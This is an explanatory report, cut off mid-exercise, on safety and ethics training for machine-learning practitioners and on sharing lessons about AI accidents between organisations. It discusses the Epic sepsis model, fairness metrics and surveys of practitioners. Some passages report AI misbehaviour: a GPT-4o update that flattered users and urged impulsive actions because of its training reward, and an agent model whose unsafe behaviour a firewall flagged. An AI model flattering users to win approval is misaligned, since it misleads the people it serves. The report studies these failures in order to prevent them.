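# Sharing safety and ethics training and expertise among machine-learning practitioners and between organisations

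## How could training and shared expertise prevent AI accidents?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an algorithm derives a system's rules from data, rather than engineers writing them. Most AI products now rely on it. The people who build these products, called ML practitioners, include researchers, engineers and data scientists, as well as the product managers, designers and testers whose decisions shape what a system does. Many proposals for safer AI start with these people. Fewer systems should go wrong if practitioners learn what others already know about how such systems fail, and if organisations share what they have learned from their own failures.

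An AI accident is unintended harm that comes from a system's design, behaviour or use. The term excludes deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an example from Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, for instance when a driver-assistance system fails to detect a lorry but the driver happens to be watching the road. Near misses are valuable because people can learn from them without anyone being harmed.

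Safety training teaches people to foresee, test for and prevent harmful failures of the systems they build. Ethics training, which overlaps with it, teaches them to recognise whom a system may wrong or harm, and to weigh and justify their design choices accordingly. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagine a phone app that screens for skin cancer. Its developer has trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, and it misses cancers on dark skin. An engineer with safety training would ask how the app performs on patients unlike those in the data. Ethics training should also prompt the engineer to ask whether to release an app whose errors fall mostly on one group, and what to tell that group.

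The best way to share knowledge also depends on what kind it is. Information consists of facts that people can write down and e-mail, such as a warning that a certain kind of training makes a chatbot flatter its users. Expertise also includes tacit knowledge, such as knowing which odd answer in a thousand deserves a second look. Documents do not capture tacit knowledge, and people pick it up mainly by working together, so a company that wants to share expertise usually has to lend out some of its staff.

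### Why accidents might grow with adoption

In 2021 most AI did fairly low-stakes work, such as ranking news feeds and targeting adverts. Arnold and Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that accidents would become more common and more destructive as AI spread to hospitals, power plants and weapons, even if AI itself got no worse. ML systems were fragile in ways that even their developers could not predict. Some malfunctioned when they met unfamiliar inputs, some pursued a goal subtly different from the one their designers intended, and some were too fast or too opaque for anyone to supervise. Organisations would deploy them anyway, because the benefits were large, the risks were uncertain and competitors were moving ahead. With enough systems in enough settings, even a very rare malfunction will eventually happen. Copies of one model also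 share its flaws, so a fault in one image-recognition algorithm can crash any car in a fleet. Weak models might also remain in use after better ones appeared, just as airlines and stock exchanges still ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

Later counts are also consistent with a growing total of accidents. Hoffmann reported in October 2025 that the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection launched in November 2020, had gathered more than 1,200 incidents and near misses, 279 of them added that year. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the database relies on journalists, which skews it towards newsworthy incidents, and it mixes accidents with deliberate harm such as deepfake pornography. Nobody knows how many uses of AI went well, so the figures cannot show whether the average system has become more or less dangerous.

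Arnold and Toner made four suggestions to US policymakers, which are an early statement of the idea that shared knowledge prevents accidents:

- Help companies share information about accidents and near misses, perhaps through a repository like the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database. Government could protect commercial secrets in the reports, or make some reports compulsory.
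- Pay for safety research, which received almost none of the billions going into AI.
- Invest in standards and testing, including a national testbed where developers could stress-test their systems.
- Work across borders, mainly with allies but possibly also with China, which faces the same accident risks.

This list includes almost nothing on training for builders. The closest item is a call to develop AI engineering into a more rigorous discipline. The training that the brief does discuss is for operators and users.

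### A failure that others already understood

Whether teaching or sharing could have prevented an accident depends on who knew about the problem beforehand. Sometimes the builders did not know about a problem that at least one organisation had already met and understood, which makes it a known failure. Sometimes the builders knew but were unable or unwilling to act. Sometimes nobody knew, and the failure was novel. Hoffmann makes a coarser distinction, in which a properly used system fails either because the available safety practices are not good enough or because developers and deployers do not apply them well enough. But people can neglect a practice out of ignorance or despite knowing better, and a course only helps with ignorance.

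A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis is an example of a known failure. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, developed a model that scores inpatients for their risk of it. Such models are usually judged by the probability that they give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.63 for 38,455 stays at Michigan's own hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all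 stays.

Much of the gap seems to come from how Epic defined its target. Its developers dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way can learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. This is a form of leakage, in which a model has access to information it should not have when it makes its prediction, so it performs better in testing than it will in use. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model scored 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped at the point where the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, when they stopped before the first sign of treatment. They suspect that the drop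 is partly due to the model's use of antibiotics as an input, though the model also had less data early in a stay.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a 2009 work that had already recognised leakage as a leading cause of error and a 2012 paper that classified its forms and recommended remedies. They still found leakage in 17 scientific fields, where it had affected 329 papers. By May 2024, the list on their Princeton University project page of the same name had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

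Safety training is meant for failures like this, where someone has already worked out what goes wrong. A teacher turns that knowledge into a question, here whether the model would still have each input before a clinician suspected anything. A practitioner then asks that question about a new system, runs a test like the one at Michigan, and fixes the problem before release. Training works this way only for the settled part of the subject, since Kapoor and Narayanan count some types of leakage as textbook errors and others as open research problems.

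Sharing expertise between organisations can also help prevent accidents. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* points out that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital whose staff have read the Michigan results has good reason to test first. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, also uses the Epic model as a warning. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as locally trained. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems but still produced many false alarms. This sequence is consistent with published criticism having led to a better product, but does not prove it.

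The case is limited evidence, because the Michigan researchers measured predictions, not injuries to patients, and it is not public whether Epic's developers knew the literature on leakage. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using other workflows had seen the odds of death from sepsis fall by 44%. Even if that is right, it does not refute the finding that clinicians at Michigan learned little from the model's warnings that they had not already suspected.

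### Knowing without acting

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. One of several changes in the update was an added training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

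OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and that the company's written principles for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks, none of which tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the model based on those users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

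There was some ignorance here too, because the testers complained about tone and style but did not name sycophancy. Still, a course on sycophancy would probably have added little, since the company already knew the concept and had a rule against it. It had no test that could stop a launch, and no process that gave weight to its testers' judgement. Its remedies were therefore procedural. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely.

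Training and sharing expertise both add to what people know, so neither prevents this kind of accident by itself. A course does not change the position of an engineer who already sees the danger but lacks the time, budget or authority to deal with it, or of a manager who expects to lose ground to a competitor by waiting. Knowledge can help indirectly. A documented failure at another company is more persuasive in a meeting than a hunch, and a product manager who has learned how sycophancy affects people may listen sooner. But the people making the decision still have the same incentives. Researchers have begun to use surveys and interviews to find out how often practitioners are in this position.

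### Failures that nobody had understood

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the reward for sounding nerdy had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the nerdy setting, probably partly because the model's own outputs were reused as training material. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, had the habit too.

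The goblin habit hurt nobody, so it was not an accident, but a dangerous habit could presumably spread the same way. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more worrying case. While training ROME, a model built to carry out software tasks by itself, its developers encountered an unanticipated class of unsafe behaviour, which was first flagged by a cloud firewall.

How new a failure is depends partly on how precisely one describes it. Practitioners knew well before 2025 that a badly chosen reward produces odd behaviour, and Arnold and Toner cover this in their brief. But OpenAI's staff still had to discover how a reward meant for one setting could shape behaviour in others. They would have learned from general training to expect some sort of trouble, but not where to look for it.

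Training cannot be relied on to prevent the first occurrence of a failure nobody yet knows about, but sharing expertise can reduce the number of repeats. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty organisations run similar systems and that each has a 2% chance per month of a particular failure. After the first accident, it takes six months to find the cause, explain it and fix the other nineteen systems. On average, there will be 19 × 0.02 × 6, or about 2.3, further accidents in that time. If the delay falls to two months, the figure is about 0.8. Comparing evidence across organisations can speed up the diagnosis, and prompt disclosure speeds up the steps after it. If the first event is a near miss and someone reports it, the first accident may never happen. Once the explanation has been shared, teachers can include the failure in courses.

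### From knowledge to fewer accidents

Training and shared expertise can prevent an accident only if several conditions are met. Someone has to teach the knowledge or pass it on, and the recipients have to understand it, which may take months of joint work if it is tacit. They then have to act on it, usually with a deadline approaching, and their organisation has to permit the action and accept any delay or expense. The knowledge also has to be relevant to the next accident.

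A weakness at any one step limits the whole process. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, knowledge would pass through all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Perfect teaching would raise that only to about 41%. The real probabilities are unknown and the steps are surely not independent, but the arithmetic shows how good courses could coexist with frequent accidents. Better teaching does very little where the obstacle is permission, as it largely was with GPT-4o.

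Relevance is the step most specific to AI. In aviation, whose safety record advocates of sharing often cite, an aircraft type stays in service for decades, so a lesson about it stays useful. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about half a year, and advice about one model's quirks can go out of date just as fast. Mistakes in method persist much longer. Princeton University's list of papers documenting leakage begins in 2001 and was still growing in 2024.

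## Do practitioners lack knowledge, or the power to act on it?

Epic's sepsis model may have failed for lack of knowledge, whereas OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite knowing about sycophancy. Training can prevent more of these failures if lack of knowledge is the more common cause. Researchers have investigated this mainly by asking practitioners, usually in studies of responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products.

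Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 such studies. They accepted peer-reviewed papers based on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods with people who build AI in industry. They left out papers that only presented a tool, papers on general software engineering, and studies confined to academics or public-sector developers. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and broader ones such as PubMed, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. The search covered 2018 to August 2025. They found two papers from 2019, the earliest year represented, and 49 from 2024. All nine reviewers had written papers of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research, so the collection may lean towards their own research community.

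### Awareness has outpaced skill and support

In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher raised it, and some believed their work posed no such issues. In later studies, practitioners could usually explain why these issues matter, even when someone else was responsible for dealing with them. Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, so they are weak evidence of change. Vaast's comparison is stronger evidence because it covers the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In 2023, they said that AI ethics had become more important.

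Early fairness checks often began with a chance discovery or an informal chat between colleagues. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established in-house testing procedures, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

But people who are aware of a problem may not know how to deal with it, or their employer may not want them to spend time on it. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers found that practitioners often lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, even when it was their job. They also found, again in more than 120 papers, that companies gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. At least 81 papers therefore report both problems (121 + 121 − 161). The counts show how many research teams came across each problem, but not which problem causes more harm.

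Low priority mostly means that fairness work gets too few people and too little time. Companies assign their software engineers and data scientists to the core model first, which leaves few for fairness testing. The product team sets the schedule, so those who do test for bias often have time only for a superficial check. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. These problems tend to be worst at start-ups, since they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

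### What missing knowledge looks like

Much of the evidence on missing knowledge comes from studies of fairness toolkits, free software packages that calculate whether a model treats groups of people differently. Several research teams that Deng and colleagues cite found that practitioners who wanted to use these toolkits did not understand how the metrics differ. For example, disparate impact compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome, while equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who merit that outcome.

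Equal opportunity and disparate impact can easily give conflicting results. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A model that approves only those 90 people does perfectly on equal opportunity, because it accepts every creditworthy applicant in both groups. It does badly on disparate impact, because it accepts the second group at half the rate of the first. If the bank instead approves the best 45 applicants from each group, the approval rates match, but it turns away a quarter of the creditworthy people in the first group and none in the second. Someone has to decide which comparison suits the product. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every metric in the toolkit without knowing what each meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

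Another common mistake is to delete the sensitive attribute. In a 2022 study by Deng and different colleagues, participants who considered sex a sensitive feature tried to remove bias by dropping or ignoring it. This seldom works, because a model can often infer sex from other inputs, such as occupation or gaps in employment. Deleting the attribute also makes it harder to check whether men and women get different results.

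Practitioners also trust explanations more than they should. Interpretability tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, and usually show the results in a chart. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists relied too heavily on charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour. For example, a chart for a sepsis model might rank antibiotics among the most important inputs. A reader who trusts the chart could think this makes medical sense, when it is a sign of leakage.

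Even correct results can go unused if only the engineers who produced them understand them. Engineers often have no training in presenting a fairness audit to designers, managers or compliance staff. Product managers and compliance staff struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build, and tend to underestimate how much work a fairness test takes.

Generative AI has made most of this harder. A loan model can only approve or refuse an application, so a tester can count the outcomes for each group. A chatbot can produce almost any text, and it is often unclear which groups an answer affects or what a fair answer would be. User researchers and policy staff have reported that these systems seemed more opaque to them than earlier ones. Knowledge about a system is also spread across companies. The developer of a general-purpose model may never see how customers use an app built on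 it, while the app's developer may know little about how the model was designed.

### Building on other people's models

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people in the second position. These developers take a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained on a large body of data, and adapt it for their own software. The researchers interviewed 18 of them, most recruited through Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download models. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and sorted all 874 incidents then in the AI Incident Database by type of failure.

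The developers said they cared about safety, and 97% of those surveyed rated the content of the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important. Far fewer seemed to do much about risks at the start of a project. Only three of the 18 interviewees described examining a dataset's contents, and only five described reading up on the model they were about to use. Methods also varied. One interviewee's company required staff to encrypt data before moving it, while a small team relied on a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office. Some tested a model's safety by asking it a few randomly chosen questions.

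Comparing the survey with real incidents suggests that practitioners underestimate the importance of irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a system for a job it was not built for. Survey respondents gave this their lowest importance score, but it was a factor in 30.9% of the incidents. However, the interviewees had not necessarily built any of the systems involved, and the database records failures that the public can see, so it provides little information about problems with data.

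This study is unusual in asking the same people about both explanations. Of the survey respondents, 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were a challenge, 83% that a lack of staff was, and 74% that a lack of time and money was. The interviews reversed this order. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about challenges, three interviewees brought up the knowledge gap, five the lack of staff and six the lack of time or money. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, and even the least popular challenge on the list got 64% agreement. The staffing answer is ambiguous, because part of the complaint was that teams had no safety specialist, and a company without one is short of both money and knowledge.

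Practitioners described a similar mixture when Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 of them, at six companies, about borrowing two methods from safety engineering (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) goes through a system one function at a time. The analyst scores each way a function could fail from 1 to 10 on the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the likelihood of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, including the people around it, and asks when each control action would be unsafe, for example because it came too late.

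The practitioners liked the structure that both methods offered, and several thought the methods would be most useful early in development. They also said they did not know how to divide a large model into functions, or how to estimate the probability of a harm to society. But their first reaction was often that their companies would not adopt such methods. One product manager said that engineers would do this work only if companies were to "dramatically change the incentive structure". A research scientist said that product teams would call an assessment nice, but point out that their performance was not measured by it. These were first impressions, formed after an introduction of about five minutes to each method. Most of the 30 practitioners specialised in the ethical risks of ML, so they felt stuck despite already knowing more than the average engineer.

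### The case that power is the bottleneck

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) argue that finding an ethical problem is often easier than acting on it. They surveyed 115 software engineers, not all of whom worked on AI, about ethical concerns with systems they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The engineers had found these problems without a checklist or toolkit from the researchers, and some had already worked out a solution.

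One interviewee was told to round down the map coordinates of properties in software that decided who could get insurance. He saw that this would wrongly deny cover to some people near the boundary of a flood zone, and proposed a third answer, "maybe", for borderline cases. The client said she did not care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned. A course could hardly have improved his response, since he recognised the harm and whom it would affect, and had a simple technical fix.

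How employers handled a concern depended largely on how much it threatened them. When an engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, a prompt investigation traced it to a data-entry mistake. Concerns about a feature someone had deliberately requested met more resistance, and concerns about a whole product or business model were the hardest to resolve. An employee at a payday lender thought objecting was pointless because the only remedy was to close the company.

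Engineers also found it easier to object if they had savings or no dependants. Those on employer-sponsored visas could have to leave the country if they lost their job and did not quickly find another. Software engineers are well paid and in demand compared with most employees, so if they cannot get a problem fixed, a junior tester or a contractor has even less chance. This is why Widder and colleagues worry about training that only teaches people to spot issues. Such training treats engineers' lack of imagination as the problem, and can divert scrutiny from the company's business decisions. Ali and Christin (2023) recount a related criticism, that companies use internal ethics research to protect their reputations.

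If practitioners mainly lack power, the remedy is to give them more. One hospital software engineer told a manager to "write me up or fire me" over a rushed update, and management reconsidered. Threats like this work better when many people make them together. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) documents 150 collective actions by technology workers and presents them as a counterweight to the pursuit of growth and profit.

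*A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), a survey of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley, also seems to support this view. About 80% agreed that developers face ethical issues at work, and over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do under pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could be used for surveillance, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, offers two explanations. Developers fear not finding another job, and their salaries are high enough to make them overlook ethical problems.

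This is weaker evidence of powerlessness than it looks, because the question was hypothetical, the sample was not random, and someone who would comply may either be unable to refuse or not mind. Over half of the respondents at social media and advertising technology firms said they would build the feature without significant objection. These people may have both knowledge and power, so a course on known failures or a union might not change what they do.

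### Training the people who give permission

Advocates of training have a good reply to the argument about power. When an engineer lacks the authority to act, somebody else usually makes the decision, and that person can learn too. A product manager who understands why a test matters can schedule it, and if a team has discussed a risk together, no single member looks like a troublemaker. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend recurring training for every role, including product managers and policy staff. In software security, *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL* reports a survey of 863 programmers, which found that they turn first to their managers and teams for help with security concerns. If the same is true in AI, a manager who knows nothing about a failure is a weak point even when the engineers understand it well.

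The crane case fits this reply well. The engineer recalled that after several high-profile crane accidents, everybody was "super on edge" about getting the simulations right. Knowledge of other people's accidents had already changed what the company was willing to investigate. It also helped that a fault in crane software is obviously bad for business.

Some developers also don't use the power they have, partly because they lack knowledge. Interviews with 40 developers for *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) showed that they had some power to intervene in the systems they worked on, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

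However, managers can understand a concern and still reject it. Another of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed objected to an app that would track employees through their personal phones. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings. But when the engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site, the manager refused because it was too much work. Training for managers can be expected to help most when they do not realise what is at stake, and less when they know but have other priorities, unless the training reaches whoever sets those priorities.

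### How far the evidence separates the two

Both problems clearly exist. More authority would not help someone who has picked the wrong fairness metric, but the engineer with the insurance software needed authority rather than more knowledge. The research cannot show how many failures come from each problem.

One reason is that each problem makes the other worse. A company that gives safety a low priority will not pay for courses or specialists, so its staff continue to lack knowledge. Staff who cannot explain a risk in terms a manager understands will find it hard to persuade the company to give safety a higher priority. An interviewer who meets such a team will hear both complaints, and at least half of the 161 papers record both.

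Interviews also probably understate ignorance, because people can report being overruled by a manager but not a failure they never noticed. This bias is most serious for Widder and colleagues, who looked for engineers with ethical concerns and so missed those who had no concerns because they had overlooked the problem. They say that their results do not show how common any concern is. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two reported controlled experiments. A more direct test would give one group of teams training, a second group protected time and the authority to delay a release, a third group both and a fourth neither, and then count how many known flaws reached users in each group.

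Complaints that companies give this work low priority appear in papers from 2019 and still appear in papers from 2025. If companies had neglected the work mainly because practitioners had not heard of the issues, these complaints should have faded as awareness rose. Their persistence suggests that courses that only raise awareness have little left to offer people who are already aware, and that skills and working conditions now matter more. The evidence is not conclusive, because testing became more routine over the same period and the studies had different participants.

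Whether practitioners mainly lack knowledge or power probably also varies between countries, because an engineer's power depends on employment law, visas and customs that differ widely. In Germany, for example, Sloane and colleagues found in 2022 that the tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run, had helped to establish ethical frameworks for AI. Deng and colleagues report that about 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, though elsewhere they put that share at 38%, and that 38.5% included participants from the United Kingdom or Europe. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

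Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, so there is least evidence about the most capable models. The reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different pressures.

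## How are practitioners trained in safety and ethics?

Practitioners mainly learn about safety and ethics at university, through training from their employer, from colleagues, and through open courses and research fellowships. These routes reach different people. Students learn about the subject before they work on a product, and the fellowships mostly attract people who want a career in AI safety. An engineer who already builds hospital software probably relies more on an employer and colleagues.

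### At university

Some universities teach ethics within technical courses. In Harvard University's Embedded EthiCS programme, for example, philosophers help teach short modules in computer science courses, so students discuss an ethical problem alongside the technique that raises it.

Courses on technical safety require more background. The syllabus of Barak's *CS 2881R*, a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, listed 13 lectures for autumn 2025. Students needed to know Python and undergraduate ML, and to be comfortable with proofs and probability. The topics included jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Groups of students also presented experiments, including one for the lecture on deception that was meant to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie.

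Barak also works at OpenAI and tells students so in the syllabus. Eight of the ten guest lecturers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Students therefore heard from people who deal with these failures at work, but most of those people worked for companies with a stake in how serious the failures seem.

Student clubs offer less demanding introductory courses. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. A club at Purdue University ran a similar seminar in early 2026, with half an hour of reading and an hour of discussion each week, or about 12 hours in all.

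### At work

Companies publish much less about how they train their own ML staff. Deng and colleagues found complaints about a lack of expertise or training in most of the papers they reviewed, so company courses either don't reach many practitioners or don't teach them enough.

Some companies offer training to outsiders. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an eight-hour course for security staff who work with language models, which the security firm SpecterOps launched with OpenAI in October 2026. In hands-on labs, they practise threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), then test and defend AI systems. Much of the course covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. These are deliberate attacks, so the course bears only indirectly on accidents. Google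 DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* is more directly relevant. Its recorded talks and exercises take 75 minutes in total and cover the problems the team expects from more capable models and its current approach to them.

People also pick up tacit knowledge on the job, without any course. A junior engineer who sits in on a model review, for example, sees which results the reviewer distrusts. But colleagues can only teach what they know, so a newcomer to the small team that protected sensitive data by verbal agreement would presumably have learned that this was good enough.

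### Open courses and fellowships

The open programmes range from short introductions to months of full-time research. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announce a free introductory course from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, on the teaching website Coursera. The three modules cover what AI can do, its major risks and governance. The organisation has also run a longer free online course, the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*. Participants committed at least five hours a week from November 2025, and the course ended with a four-week project.

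BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic start-up, runs *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course taken over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then spend two hours discussing the material online with about eight others and an expert. BlueDot reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022.

People who want to practise the engineering can apply to ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), an in-person bootcamp of four to five weeks. Its ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026. Other groups reuse its materials. In AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, up to 12 people at a time work through them with an instructor. The programme runs on 14 Saturdays from November 2026 and is free apart from a refundable $300 deposit.

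MATS, a research fellowship, comes closest to an apprenticeship. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a round with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, in which fellows joined research projects with groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team. This is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge, but it is so expensive that nobody is likely to train every data scientist this way. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. A round of 120 fellows on those terms would cost about $5.2 million before housing, food and the mentors' time.

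These programmes mostly aim to bring people into AI safety careers. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Both programmes attract people who already want such jobs, so the figures do not show how many would have found one without the training. They also do not cover practitioners who stay in their current jobs and build ordinary products.

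### Two traditions and their gaps

Unlike ethics courses, which start from the people a system affects, technical safety courses start from the model. BlueDot's participants learn about evaluations, which measure what a model can and will do, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also study interpretability and ways to train, restrict and supervise models, including models whose work people cannot easily check. Other courses, such as Barak's, spend more time on robustness, meaning whether a model still works properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

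Both traditions can identify the same flaw. An ethics class would attribute the skin cancer app's errors to unfair data, and a technical class would attribute them to distributional shift, meaning that a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. But a student can finish a technical course able to measure how often a model fails without having practised deciding for whom the failures matter most. Some teachers fill part of this gap. Barak's syllabus, for example, also included lectures on economic effects, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses.

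Ethics courses have the opposite problem. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) gives designers a checklist of 21 questions, including whether someone monitors and addresses false positives and false negatives. The developers of Epic's sepsis model could probably have said yes, since they had measured its accuracy. They needed to know about leakage to see that the measurement was misleading. BlueDot's listed topics mainly concern advanced models and do not include leakage either, so an engineer could take both courses and still make Epic's mistake.

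### What safety engineering would add

*Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) describes how safety engineers turn possible harms into requirements they can test. Engineers first identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. For each hazard, they write safety requirements that limit the system's contribution to it. They then produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

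Rismani and colleagues showed practitioners two methods of analysing hazards, FMEA and STPA. McDermid and Jia use another, the bow-tie diagram. The analyst writes the hazard in the middle and traces its causes to the left and its consequences to the right. The team can then look for safeguards on the left to prevent the hazard and on the right to limit the damage if it happens.

Their example is a model, unrelated to Epic's, that recommends treatment for sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. At each step it picks one of five dose levels for intravenous fluids and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The hazard is a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. The right side of the diagram shows the possible consequences. A rapid increase can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and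 a rapid decrease can cause blood pressure to collapse. The left side shows the immediate cause, which is that the model recommends changing the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Further left, the diagram shows why this might happen: the hazard analysis missed a necessary limit, the developers did not train or check the model thoroughly enough, or the software has a fault.

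Once the team has defined the hazard this precisely, it can count how often the hazard occurs. McDermid and Jia found that the original model recommended a sudden major change for 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% in the treatment clinicians had given. They turned the finding into explicit safety requirements and went back to work on the model. They had found the problem by combining medical knowledge of what harms patients with a systematic study of the model's behaviour, and a course on fairness metrics or jailbreaks would not have led them to it.

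In 2020, McDermid and Jia thought that work on safety engineering was having limited impact on AI developers. Some teachers have since included it in their courses. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), the textbook for the Center for AI Safety's courses, covers safety engineering and the study of complex systems. However, none of the three modules in the short Coursera version is devoted to safety engineering.

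### One training session in full

Prégent and Grinbaum, who work at the French research organisation CEA, designed their training for people who know that fairness or oversight matters but don't know what to build. They cite a 2026 survey of people who had particular trouble turning ethical requirements into design and who wanted to practise on realistic cases. The session lasts about three hours. After half an hour of theory, participants spend 90 minutes on an exercise in groups of up to seven, then compare answers with the other groups for 45 to 60 minutes.

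Each group has four tasks: find the ethical issues, link them to general requirements, choose practical measures, and look for tensions between the requirements. The requirements come from a list that an expert group produced for the European Commission in 2020. They are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

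The exercise for designers is about RoboCab, a fictional self-driving taxi service. Passengers have no safety controls in the car, but staff at a remote centre can step in. Two incidents have gone badly:

- At a hospital, an elderly patient rejects a pick-up point around the corner, so the app offers the main entrance, which is a restricted emergency zone. An ambulance arrives with its lights flashing and its siren off, and the taxi stops in its way. A remote operator moves the taxi after two minutes.
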